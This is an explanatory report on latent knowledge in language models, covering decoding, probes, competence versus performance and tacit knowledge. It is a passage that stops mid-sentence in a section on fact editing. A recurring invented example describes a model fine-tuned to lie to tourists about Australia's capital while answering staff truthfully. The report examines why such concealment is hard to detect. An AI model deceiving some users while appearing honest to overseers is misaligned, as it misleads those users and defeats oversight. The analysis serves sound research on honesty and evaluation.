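# Latent knowledge and the competence-performance distinction in language models

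## How a model can have information it does not state

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models further trained to answer questions. Latent knowledge is information that a model has and uses, or could use, but does not report. For example, a model may name the wrong city when a user asks for a country's capital, but give the right one when it continues an encyclopaedia article. Researchers disagree about whether to call such information knowledge.

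Two older ideas bear on the disagreement. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance, roughly an ability from its use on a given occasion. Philosophers have also studied tacit knowledge, which guides what people do even when they cannot state it. The practical problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, is how to get a model to report the information it has when nobody can check the report.

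### From a prediction to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give Sydney 67%, Canberra 24% and Melbourne 9%. A separate, simple procedure then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so here it produces Sydney every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model answers Canberra about one time in four.

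Many tasks can be framed as next-word prediction. In an example from Stanford University lecture slides, a model classifies the sentiment of a sentence after receiving the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". The answer is whichever of "positive" and "negative" the model gives the higher probability as the next word.

The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. Suppose the question is who wrote the poem *Ozymandias*, and the model gives "John" 50% and "Percy" 40% as the first token. After "John", it gives "Keats" 60% and "Clare" 40%. After "Percy", it gives "Shelley" 100%. The full answers then have probabilities of 30% for John Keats, 20% for John Clare and 40% for Percy Shelley. The correct answer, Percy Shelley, is the most probable, but greedy decoding picks the most probable token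 at each step, so it outputs "John Keats". This is one reason why Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, doubt that a single generated answer can establish what knowledge a model has.

Repeated sampling helps, but it can still miss a word that the model sometimes produces. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Knowing Without Naming* that a word with a 10% chance of appearing on each draw has a 12% chance of never appearing in twenty draws.

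### Layers, hidden states and logits

Between the text and the probabilities lies a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token position the model holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, and every layer adds its own list to the running total. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes this as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}),

where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is whatever that layer computes from the state before it.

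The last hidden state determines the prediction. Each token in the vocabulary has its own fixed list of numbers, the same length as the hidden state. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to get the token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne give the 67%, 24% and 9% above.

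Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but an example with three can show how the higher-scoring answer can change between layers. Suppose the prompt is "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Answer YES or NO." The token YES is represented by the list (1, 0, 0) and NO by (0, 2, 0), and each token's logit is the dot product of its list with the hidden state. Halfway through the layers, the hidden state is (1, 2, −1), which would give YES a logit of 1 and NO a logit of 4. A later layer adds (3, −1, 0), making the final state (4, 1, −1). YES now has a logit of 4 and NO has a logit of 2, so the model answers YES.

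The logit margin is the difference between the two scores, here +2. If the decoder can choose only between these two words, a positive margin produces YES and a negative one produces NO.

The third number stayed at −1 throughout. Both tokens' lists multiply it by zero, so it has no effect on the answer. If it is −1 for false statements and +1 for true ones, the final state still contains the correct verdict even though the model gives the wrong one.

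### Probes and AUC

A probe is a tool for finding numbers of that kind. A researcher collects statements already known to be true or false, runs the model on each, and saves the hidden states. The researcher then trains a small classifier to separate true statements from false ones using only those hidden states, and judges it by how well it classifies statements that weren't used in training. In the example above, a probe would learn to rely on the third number.

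Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

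AUC does not depend on the threshold between yes and no, so it is also useful for logit margins. Suppose a model's margins are +5 and +4 on two true statements and +3 and +2 on two false ones. All four are positive, so the model answers YES to all four and gets half right. But both true statements have higher margins than both false ones, so the AUC is 1. Subtracting 3.5 from every margin would make all four answers correct. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, call this miscalibration, meaning that the ranking is sound but the threshold is in the wrong place.

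A good probe score does not establish that a model has or uses the information being probed. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself instead of decoding the model's solution, and that a model may not use information that a probe can decode. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, therefore treat a successful reading as a fact about "decodability under a named reader rather than about belief or knowledge".

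### What training does to the answers

A model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes, start out random. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The score at each position is the natural logarithm of that probability. If the next token is "Canberra" and the model gave it a probability of 24%, the score is −1.43; at 90% it would be −0.11.

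This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Brazil?", because questions often come in lists.

Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with good replies. Developers then usually add preference tuning, which rewards the replies that people, or another model standing in for them, rate higher. Van Duijn and colleagues leave open whether post-training adds much knowledge or mostly provides an interface to knowledge from pre-training. Preference tuning is also a reason to expect gaps between hidden states and answers because, as Villuri and colleagues point out, the reward depends on the reply, and nothing directly supervises the states behind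 it.

### Five routes to one wrong answer

Imagine five models that all receive the question about Sydney and all answer YES.

One model never learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Its training text rarely mentioned Canberra but very often mentioned Sydney alongside Australia, so when asked whether Sydney is the capital, it guesses YES from that association.

A model may fail to answer a question because it never stored the fact, or because the fact is in its parameters and the question fails to bring it out. In the second case, a model that misses a question whose answer is Canberra may still continue the passage "In 1927 the parliament of Australia moved from Melbourne to" with "Canberra". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case an empty shelf and the second a lost key. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis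 played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to say which famous band first played there. Xia and colleagues describe lost keys with two terms from the psychology of memory. The item is "available", since a small hint such as a first letter brings it out, but it is not "accessible" on demand. An accuracy score counts both cases as the same error, although an empty shelf calls for more training data or a larger model, and a lost key calls for better ways of using what the model has already stored.

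The model in the worked example reaches the right verdict in its middle layers but loses it when a later layer adds a stronger signal, such as a push towards Sydney wherever the text asks for the capital. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, calls this a routing failure, as opposed to a representation failure, in which the right verdict never forms. Ruscio and Thompson similarly distinguish "read" (a reader can decode the right token from the intermediate states) from "write" (the token ranks first at the output). A model can also lose the right verdict at the last step, through a misplaced threshold.

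A fourth model is a base model without any post-training. It does not treat "Answer YES or NO" as an instruction, and it produces YES because that word has just appeared. Yet it assigns a much higher probability to "The capital of Australia is Canberra" than to the same sentence with Sydney in it. Van Duijn and colleagues compare such a model to a child who fails a test because she does not understand the wording of the question. A format failure can also produce a reply that contains neither YES nor NO.

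The last model conceals the fact. A tour company in Sydney has fine-tuned it to tell tourists that they are visiting the capital, but it answers correctly when staff ask.

The question about Sydney cannot separate these models, so an investigator would need other tests. In this invented set, they come out as follows.

| Why the model answers YES | Continues the 1927 passage with "Canberra" | Continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" | A probe reads "false" during the question | Answers NO to staff |
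|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the fact | no | no | no | no |
| Has it, does not recall it | yes | no | no | no |
| Loses it in a late layer | yes | no | yes | no |
| Lacks the format | yes | yes | no | no |
| Conceals it | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Real cases are harder to classify. The tour company could also have trained its model to write "Sydney" in every passage, and the model would then appear to lack the information on the first two tests. The probe gives the same reading whether a layer is faulty or the model is concealing the information. An investigator can use the last column to distinguish these two cases, but only after guessing that staff get a different answer.

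### Honesty and accuracy

All five models gave a false answer, but only the tour company's model may have been dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines inaccuracy and lying separately. A model is inaccurate when its beliefs don't match the facts. It lies when it states something that differs from what it believes, with the intent of causing the receiver to believe the statement. A model can therefore be honest even if many of its beliefs are false, and being well informed does not prevent it from lying. A test that only checks answers against the facts will tend to make better-informed models look more honest.

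Whether a model counts as lying then depends on how we identify B, its belief. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. By that standard, the tour company's model believes that Canberra is the capital and lies to tourists. The model with the faulty layer says Sydney even without such pressure, so it counts as honest but mistaken, although its middle layers carry the correct answer.

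### Which of these is knowing?

The rest of this report addresses which of the five cases count as knowing and what test decides this. Current definitions give conflicting answers.

Calderon and colleagues set two behavioural standards. A model *encodes* a fact if, on at least one task resembling its training text, more than half of its gradable answers are right. It *knows* the fact only if it passes that mark on every question in a set that varies the wording and swaps what is given with what is asked. None of the five models would meet the second standard if a tourist asked the questions. Because the method cannot detect withholding, a model that concealed a fact from everybody would look like one that could not recall it.

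Villuri and colleagues define a model as *knowing* something at a given layer to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from the hidden states there, and as *expressing* it to the degree that the model's answers predict it. By this definition, the faulty-layer model and the tour company's model both know that Sydney is not the capital. The model that needs the 1927 passage does not know this while it is answering the question, because its hidden states do not encode it at that point.

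Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. They pair each correct answer with each plausible but incorrect one, and measure knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, a measure closely related to AUC. With the probabilities given earlier, Canberra scores higher than Melbourne but lower than Sydney, so the model's knowledge measured by output probabilities is 0.5. If a probe on the hidden states scored Canberra above both cities, the model's knowledge measured by the probe would be 1. When knowledge measured by an internal score clearly exceeds knowledge measured by every score based on output probabilities, across a set of facts, they call the excess hidden knowledge.

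The faulty-layer model knows the answer if we judge by the probe, but believes the opposite if we judge by its behaviour. The probe's success shows that the information is present, but not whether anything else in the model depends on it. In the worked example, the third number was perfectly readable, but the answer would have been the same without it.

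## The competence-performance distinction and whether it applies to models

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence from performance. Competence is a speaker's idealised knowledge of the grammar of a language. Performance is what the speaker says and understands on real occasions, when memory, attention and slips of the tongue can keep them from showing what they know. Researchers dispute whether the distinction applies to language models, and those who think it does draw the line in different places.

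### A grammatical sentence that few people can read

English lets a speaker describe a noun by putting a clause after it. "The letter arrived" can become "The letter the lawyer wrote arrived". Applying the same rule to "the lawyer" gives "The letter the lawyer the bank hired wrote arrived". Most readers get lost in that sentence, although it is grammatical. It means that the bank hired the lawyer, the lawyer wrote the letter, and the letter arrived. Linguists call this pattern centre-embedding because each new clause sits in the middle of the one before.

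The difficulty seems to come from memory. "The bank hired the lawyer who wrote the letter that arrived" has as many clauses but is easy to follow. In the centre-embedded version, the reader has to hold three nouns in mind before the first verb, then match the verbs to them in reverse order. A reader who joins each noun to its verb in pencil will usually understand the sentence without learning any new grammar.

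Without idealisation, a linguist would have to write the limit into the grammar, perhaps as a ban on more than one embedded clause. But the limit depends on noise, tiredness and whether the person can write things down, so the grammar would have to change with them. Chomsky instead states the rule without a limit and uses a theory of memory to explain the limit. This idealisation is testable because it predicts that people should start to read the sentence as the rule dictates when the load on their memory is reduced.

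On the traditional reading of Chomsky, competence is knowledge and performance is the use of that knowledge. The philosopher John Collins instead takes the distinction to be an abstraction. Speaking and understanding depend on several systems working together, and the linguist separates one from the rest to study it. The linguist can do this without using the word "knowledge". Collins also rejects an argument that the peculiar evidence behind the theories of generative linguistics, Chomsky's school, gives the word real content.

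On the traditional reading, the distinction applies to a model only if the model can know things, while on Collins's reading, the model must contain a system that does one job and that researchers can study separately from its other systems. Collins's condition is easier to investigate because researchers can inspect every number in a model. A model might still not meet it, since nothing in training requires a network to keep its grammar or its facts in a separable part.

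### From speakers to machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machine learning. Systems that come close to human accuracy also fail in ways no human would, and Firestone asks when such a failure reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is only superficial.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, start from what psychologists call a double dissociation between competence and performance, meaning that each can occur without the other. A student can pass an exam by cheating, or know the subject well and fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models question whether a good score shows competence but accept a bad score as proof that the model lacks it.

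Millière and Rathkopf redefine competence and performance to avoid assuming that models know things. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. An auxiliary factor is anything that affects performance without being part of the competence under test. It may be the absence of something the task requires, such as motivation, as when an animal fails to touch a mark on its face in the mirror test because it doesn't care about the mark. It may be a competing process, as when a bilingual child's words from one language interfere with her use of the other. It may also be too little space to work through the task, as when a student fails a sum in her head but solves it on paper.

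They illustrate the danger with a dispute over nested sentences like the one about the letter. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in such sentences. Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When the prompt included a few worked examples, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

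In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin approach the same problem through the philosophy of ability. On their account, a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A tester must first decide what counts as success. In their example, a test that used only vases from another dynasty would be weak evidence of whether a man can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. The standard of success may concern a model's internal states as well as its outputs.

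The tester must also decide what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify it with the function that turns tokens into logits, which the architecture and parameters fix. They treat the decoding procedure, any content filters and any hidden instructions as conditions of the test. By this standard, the model that wrote "John Keats" under greedy decoding, while giving Percy Shelley the highest probability overall, failed because of the test conditions. Another decoding procedure would have produced the right name from the same model.

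### Two objections from linguistics

The linguist Roni Katzir denies that language models make performance errors, writing that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". People misread centre-embedded sentences because they run short of working memory, and they often recover on a second reading. Katzir's example was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which could not work out who did what in a centre-embedded sentence and did no better when Katzir told it to think longer. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) quotes Katzir's remark and reconstructs the reasoning behind it. On this reasoning, the architecture, the parameters and the preceding text together determine the probabilities of the next token, and the model computes those probabilities in full every time. Fatigue and time pressure don't affect the computation,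 so nothing can make the model's performance fall short of its competence.

Determinism does not settle whether the distinction applies to language models. A pocket calculator whose display has lost its middle bar shows 0 whenever the answer is 8, yet its adding circuit is sound, as anyone who opened the case could confirm. Whether the distinction applies to a language model depends on whether the model has parts related in the way the circuit and display are, and a deterministic model may or may not have them.

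The point about time was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it no longer holds for newer models. GPT-3.5 began its second reply with the same verdict as its first, so it had done no extra work before answering. Reasoning models write a lot of intermediate text before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues in which letting a model write more of this text raised its scores on hard mathematics and science questions. Katzir took recovery with more time as the sign of a performance error, and these models do recover when given more time.

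Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, concedes that bad decoding methods and unfair test conditions, which can make a model look less capable than it is, are not quite what generative linguists mean by performance. Millière finds a closer analogue inside the network, where one circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular computation) may compete with another to determine the output.

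The philosopher Gabe Dupre raises a separate doubt. Models learn from what people have written, which is performance. If competence and performance differ as much as generative linguists believe, training a model to imitate performance is unlikely to give it competence. Dupre allows that it could happen in principle, but thinks it would be surprising. A model that matches human scores on a grammar test might still do so through computations quite unlike ours. As Millière observes, the argument depends on competence and performance differing that much, and many linguists outside the generative school think the gap is small.

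Some evidence supports Dupre. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models in several languages, found that models which translate well are near chance at deciding whether a sentence is correct, and that they lean towards accepting errors. Native speakers often make many of the errors in the test, so these errors are common in the training text. A model may therefore have learned how people write, mistakes included. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the benchmark measures command of the prescriptive standard, the usage that an educated speaker would approve, whereas Chomsky's competence is whatever grammar speakers actually have. The benchmark also relies on asking models for a judgement, and a model may fail to give one for reasons that have little to do with grammar.

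Other findings count against this doubt. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe models that had seen only sentences with the subject next to the verb, yet still made the verb agree with its subject when many words separated them. A learner that merely copied the surface of its training text would not be expected to do this.

Both objections concern models as theories of human beings, and Katzir has since found a more modest use for them in that role. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Katzir, uses models as stand-ins for theories that assume little about language, to see which patterns such theories could explain. What matters for latent knowledge is whether a model has abilities of its own that its answers fail to show, which it could have even if it lacked human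 grammar altogether. Dupre's point about grammar also applies to facts in one respect. People often write as if Sydney were the capital of Australia, so a model that predicts text well should give "Sydney" some probability, whatever else it has stored about Canberra.

### Four places to draw the line

Hu and Levy propose to draw the competence-performance distinction between string probabilities and prompted answers. A string probability is the probability a model assigns to a sentence as text, so a researcher can check whether "Every child has studied" gets a higher probability than "Every child have studied". A prompted answer is the model's reply when asked which of the two is better English. In their experiments, string probabilities usually gave better results, and Hu and Levy suggest treating them as the model's competence. On this view, prompting interferes with performance because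 the model has to apply its grammar and also answer a question about the outcome.

This is an odd distinction by Chomsky's standards. The prompted answer is also a string probability, that of "1" or "2" after a longer text, so the distinction separates two uses of one function, neither of which could count as an inner system. String probabilities also depend on everything that makes a sentence likely, not just its grammar. Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but very improbable. Comparing the probabilities of sentences that differ in a single word removes most of this problem.

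This distinction at least offers a clear way to check whether a model's wrong answer can be excused. If the model also gives the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability, the difficulty of reporting cannot explain its failure. The check requires access to the probabilities, however. OpenAI stopped letting outsiders read arbitrary token probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

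Drawing the competence-performance line between hidden states and outputs comes closer to Collins's idea of one system among several. The best illustration is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the network had already formed a circuit that could handle any sum, but it kept getting unfamiliar sums wrong because answers it had memorised for the training sums interfered. Its scores improved only after further training removed the memorised answers. Researchers can identify both the competence and the interference as mechanisms in the network.

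A successful probe shows that an internal state carries information about something. This is only one of four conditions that *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives as jointly sufficient for the state to represent that thing. The other three are that the system can exploit the information, that exploiting it enables robust behaviour concerning the thing, and that the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, because a person who navigates by it does nothing that concerns ink.

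The third number in the first section's worked example is in the same position as the ink, because it tracked whether the statement was true but had no effect on either logit. Yetman leaves open whether all four conditions are necessary, so failing them does not strictly rule the number out as competence. But to call it competence, somebody would have to find other behaviour that depends on it, by changing it and seeing what else changes. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's hidden states, the model got worse at making verbs agree. After a result like that, interference from the layers in between is a credible explanation of an error.

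Developers build chatbots in two stages, which suggests another way to draw the distinction. Pre-training would supply the competence, and post-training would shape its use. The base model answered YES about Sydney only because it lacked the format, an interference that post-training would remove. In the tour company's model, however, the extra training added an obstacle.

Post-training changes a model's parameters, so on Harding and Sharadin's way of counting, the chatbot is a different model from the base model. The base model's success therefore doesn't show that the chatbot has the ability and merely fails to use it. A researcher who thinks the chatbot has kept the ability needs evidence from the chatbot itself. One way to get it is to give the chatbot a passage to continue. Another is to fine-tune it briefly on a handful of questions, then test it on facts that those questions didn't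 cover. If it now gets those facts right, it cannot have learned them from the fine-tuning. Success after heavy retraining on the subject itself would not show that the chatbot had kept the ability, because the retraining might have taught it the answers.

The last candidate distinction, between a quick answer and an answer after reasoning, is the closest to Chomsky's reader with a pencil. A model has a fixed number of layers for each token, and Millière and Rathkopf cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that models of the standard design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Each token that the model writes gives it another pass. Huginn, a model by Geiping and colleagues, can instead repeat its internal computation without writing anything. In one test sentence, somebody put glow sticks into jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. Huginn favoured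 "jars" as the missing word after a few rounds of computation and "glow sticks" after more rounds. Neither the question nor the parameters had changed, so a shortage of computation had interfered with the earlier answer.

Written reasoning can do more than compensate for limited resources, because each step also extends what the model can compute. With no limit on the number of steps, a model would count as competent at anything it could eventually work out, as if a student knew every theorem she might one day prove. The tester therefore has to set the limit in advance. The reasoning supports a claim of existing competence to the extent that it applies the same rule the model uses in easier cases, as a reader does when she works through a hard sentence with a pencil.

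### When "it was only performance" becomes an excuse

Someone defending a claim of competence can use these four lines of argument to explain away any failure. If the prompt was clear, they can suggest that a rival circuit interfered, and if nobody can find one, that the model needed to reason for longer. A claim compatible with every possible result would be unfalsifiable and therefore empty.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we can infer from a failure that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with its having the capacity. The paper presents this as a warning to sceptics, but the "equally good" condition also applies to those who defend a model's competence. Explaining away a failure without identifying a particular obstacle explains very little. Linguists could blame memory for readers' trouble with centre-embedding because they could identify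 the obstacle, remove it and watch readers improve. Defenders of a model's competence should do the same, and should name the obstacle before seeing the result.

People may disagree about whether an obstacle shows a lack of competence or is auxiliary, meaning that it only limits performance. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match people at letter puzzles such as "if ABCD changes to ABCE, what does IJKL change to?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a programming language. Millière and Rathkopf, who recount the exchange, propose that an obstacle is auxiliary if it arises in parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds. If a model solves the ordinary puzzles without counting, counting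 is auxiliary, and a tool that counts should restore its scores. A critic can reply that coping with an unfamiliar order is what reasoning by analogy means. No experiment will settle that, because the two sides use "analogical reasoning" for different abilities, which is a good reason to fix the standard of success before the test.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations, presenting each problem in two versions. For chains of up to 128 steps, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were right at least 94.0% of the time on the original version, and their answers to the two versions agreed at least 87.9% of the time. At 1,024 steps, GPT-5's accuracy was 76.0% and its agreement was only 67.0%. Accuracy alone can hide this inconsistency. In one comparison, 278 pairs had a correct answer only in one version and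 314 only in the other, so the two versions received similar scores.

The study treats the result as a failure of competence across the full range of lengths, which seems too quick. The sentence about the bank's lawyer also comes in two versions with the same content, and people can read one and not the other. A memory limit would produce this kind of sensitivity to presentation under a heavy load. The results for weaker models are stronger evidence of a failure of competence. Three of them, including Qwen3.5-27B, lost between 14 and 17 points of agreement when the chain grew from 4 steps to 8, and a shortage of memory is a much less plausible explanation at that length.

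Some results would count against competence on any of the four lines. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that does addition from a giant table of memorised sums. It would answer every sum in the table and fail on new ones. A clearer prompt or more room to work would not help, because the model would have no general method for adding. A critic can also set a standard that no one could meet. Millière warns against requiring near-perfect scores from a network before crediting it with a competence, while excusing people's mistakes as performance errors.

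### Why withholding fits neither side

The tour company's model answers that Sydney is the capital when a tourist asks and that it is not when a staff member asks. Its competence seems sound, but it would be strange to call its answer to tourists a performance error, because every part of the model worked as the company intended. The factors that Chomsky set aside were limits and accidents, such as slips of the tongue, and a lie told in a well-formed sentence is neither.

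Millière and Rathkopf define performance as closeness to a standard of success. By that definition, the model performs badly when measured against the truth but perfectly when measured against the company's wishes. Their closest case is the animal that could pass the mirror test but fails because it ignores the mark on its face. However, the animal doesn't use its self-recognition during the test, whereas a model that reliably misleads people over many questions has to use its knowledge of the right answers to avoid giving them.

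Harding and Sharadin's account explains this case better. The model has the capability because it could tell tourists the truth if it tried, but it does not try. Their account then depends on what trying means for a model, and they do not assume that a model is an agent. In practice, somebody who sees only the replies to tourists cannot tell whether a model isn't trying or would fail even if it tried.

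The usual remedies for a performance error don't help with that. Clearer questions, worked examples and extra time remove obstacles, and the tour company's model faces none. Extra time might even make its story more consistent. A tester who tried every remedy and still got "Sydney" would be inclined to conclude that the model had never learned that Canberra is Australia's capital.

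## Accounts of tacit knowledge and what they require of a model

A model that tells every tourist that Sydney is the capital of Australia may or may not have stored the fact that it is Canberra, and its replies are consistent with both possibilities. Philosophers of language met a similar problem with grammar. English speakers follow rules that few of them could state, so Chomsky credited them with tacit knowledge of the rules. But more than one set of rules fits what English speakers say, so an account of tacit knowledge has to explain what makes one of these sets the one they know. The philosophers' answers depend on what happens inside the speaker, and researchers can look for the same things inside a model.

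### Rules that fit and rules that guide

The philosopher W. V. Quine posed the problem with a story about Danish schoolboys, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes. One school teaches English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and another uses a streamlined modern one. The two grammars allow the same sentences, so the boys all speak alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned it.

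We can tell from the lessons which grammar guides each boy. Most people learn their first language without a textbook, so we can't tell from their history in the same way which grammar guides them. They might only conform to the rules, as a cyclist rounding a corner conforms to equations of physics she has never seen.

Further observation can sometimes help show which rule a system uses. The philosopher Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that tells cats from dogs by either their ears (pointy or floppy) or their pupils (slitted or round). A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which feature the network uses. Quine's two grammars classify every sentence the same way, so no such test exists for the boys.

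Gareth Evans answered Quine in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using a language with 100 sentences. Each sentence combines one of ten names, "a" to "j", with one of ten predicates, "F" to "O". If "a" stands for John and "F" means bald, "Fa" means that John is bald.

One theory of this language has 100 axioms, or basic statements, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21, one for each of the twenty words and one for how a name and a predicate combine. Both theories assign the same meanings to the 100 sentences, so both fit a speaker who understands them all.

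For Evans, a speaker tacitly knows the word-by-word theory if she has a separate disposition for each word, with a single state underlying everything she does with that word. A speaker who tacitly knows the list has 100 unconnected dispositions. The two speakers differ in how their abilities change. The sentences can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each name and a row for each predicate.

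Suppose a speaker understands the ninety sentences containing the first nine names, and then learns that "Fj" means that Jack is bald. If she has a state for each word, she can work out that "j" stands for Jack and understand the other nine sentences containing "j" without being taught them. If she has only a list of sentences and their meanings, learning "Fj" doesn't help her understand the other nine.

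Loss follows the same pattern. An injury that destroys the state for "a" removes the whole column of ten sentences and leaves the other ninety intact. A speaker with a list could lose "Fa" and keep every other sentence. If an injury destroyed ten of the list's 100 items at random, the chance that they would form a complete row or column would be about 1 in 870 billion.

People also revise their beliefs about meanings. A speaker may discover from a conversation about "Fa" that "a" stands for James, not John. If she has a state for each word, she will understand all ten sentences containing "a" differently, whereas a speaker with a list will change her mind only about "Fa".

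These patterns are strong evidence, but they can mislead. A speaker with a list might store the ten sentences about John so close together in her brain that one injury could destroy them all. Evans's method also works only where two theories attribute the speaker's abilities to different sets of states. If both theories have one axiom per word and differ only in how they phrase the axioms, they predict the same learning, loss and revision, and Quine's question about which of them she knows remains open.

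### Davies's three conditions

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Martin Davies set out conditions for attributing tacit knowledge to connectionist networks, which are systems of many simple connected units and include language models. He places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge, in which a system contains a statement of a rule and consults it, and knowledge in a weak sense, which requires only that the system's behaviour conform to the rule, regardless of its internal workings.

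Budding explains the conditions with a toy network that outputs either "Paris" or "Berlin" to complete prompts about tourist attractions, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to".

- *Semantic description* requires the inputs and outputs to represent something. The prompts and city names clearly do. Describing them by their meaning also brings out patterns, since many differently worded prompts concern the same fact.
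- *Causal systematicity*, the main condition, requires a single mechanism inside the network to mediate all the input-output transitions that share a pattern. The toy network meets it if one component leads from every prompt about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", and another leads from every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin". A network that has memorised each prompt with its answer fails, even if it gives the same answers.
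- *Syntactic structure* requires the inputs that share a meaning to share a physical property too, one that sends them to the same mechanism. A vending machine can't detect what a coin is worth, so it goes by size and weight, which coins of the same value have in common. Davies calls such a property syntactic, though it has nothing to do with grammar.

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations have syntactic structure. These networks represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee". If no single pattern occurs in every input about coffee, nothing ensures that all those inputs reach the same mechanism. The network then also lacks causal systematicity, and therefore tacit knowledge.

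Budding replies that Davies's condition is too strict. A language model's embedding layer turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that the model can therefore recognise related inputs and process them in similar ways, even though no identical pattern is present in all of them. This weaker version of the condition requires only that similar inputs lie close together.

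Close representations are not enough to establish a shared mechanism. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate may well have close representations because both are famous European landmarks, yet the toy network has to map them to different cities. Budding accepts that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take identical paths, and turns to experiments for indirect evidence.

The reply may also include an unnecessary concession. In most current models, the embedding layer gives a token the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, and later layers add the influence of the context. Inputs that contain the token "coffee" therefore share an exact property at the embedding layer. But "the Eiffel Tower" and "the tallest structure at the 1889 World's Fair" refer to the same thing with different words, so they share no such property. For knowledge of facts, the argument therefore has to depend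 mainly on the experiments.

### Editing a fact

Budding relies on an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who set out in 2022 to find where a language model stores facts. Each layer of a model like theirs has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms the hidden state at each word position separately.

Meng and colleagues began with a method called causal tracing. They took a prompt that the model completed correctly, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and corrupted the numbers inside the model until it no longer predicted "Paris". They then restored the original numbers piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back, and found that the MLPs in the middle layers were important. They suggested that these MLPs store keys and values, where a key represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower,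 and its value represents properties of that subject, including its location.

Rank-one model editing (ROME) tests this by rewriting individual entries. It changes an MLP's parameters so that the key for the Eiffel Tower retrieves a new value that leads the model to output "Rome". The edit takes effect at the last token of the subject's name, here "Tower".

A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how one edit can affect many sentences. Suppose the module multiplies a key k by a matrix W to produce the value Wk, and an editor wants the new value u instead. The simplest edit of this kind changes the value for any other key x by

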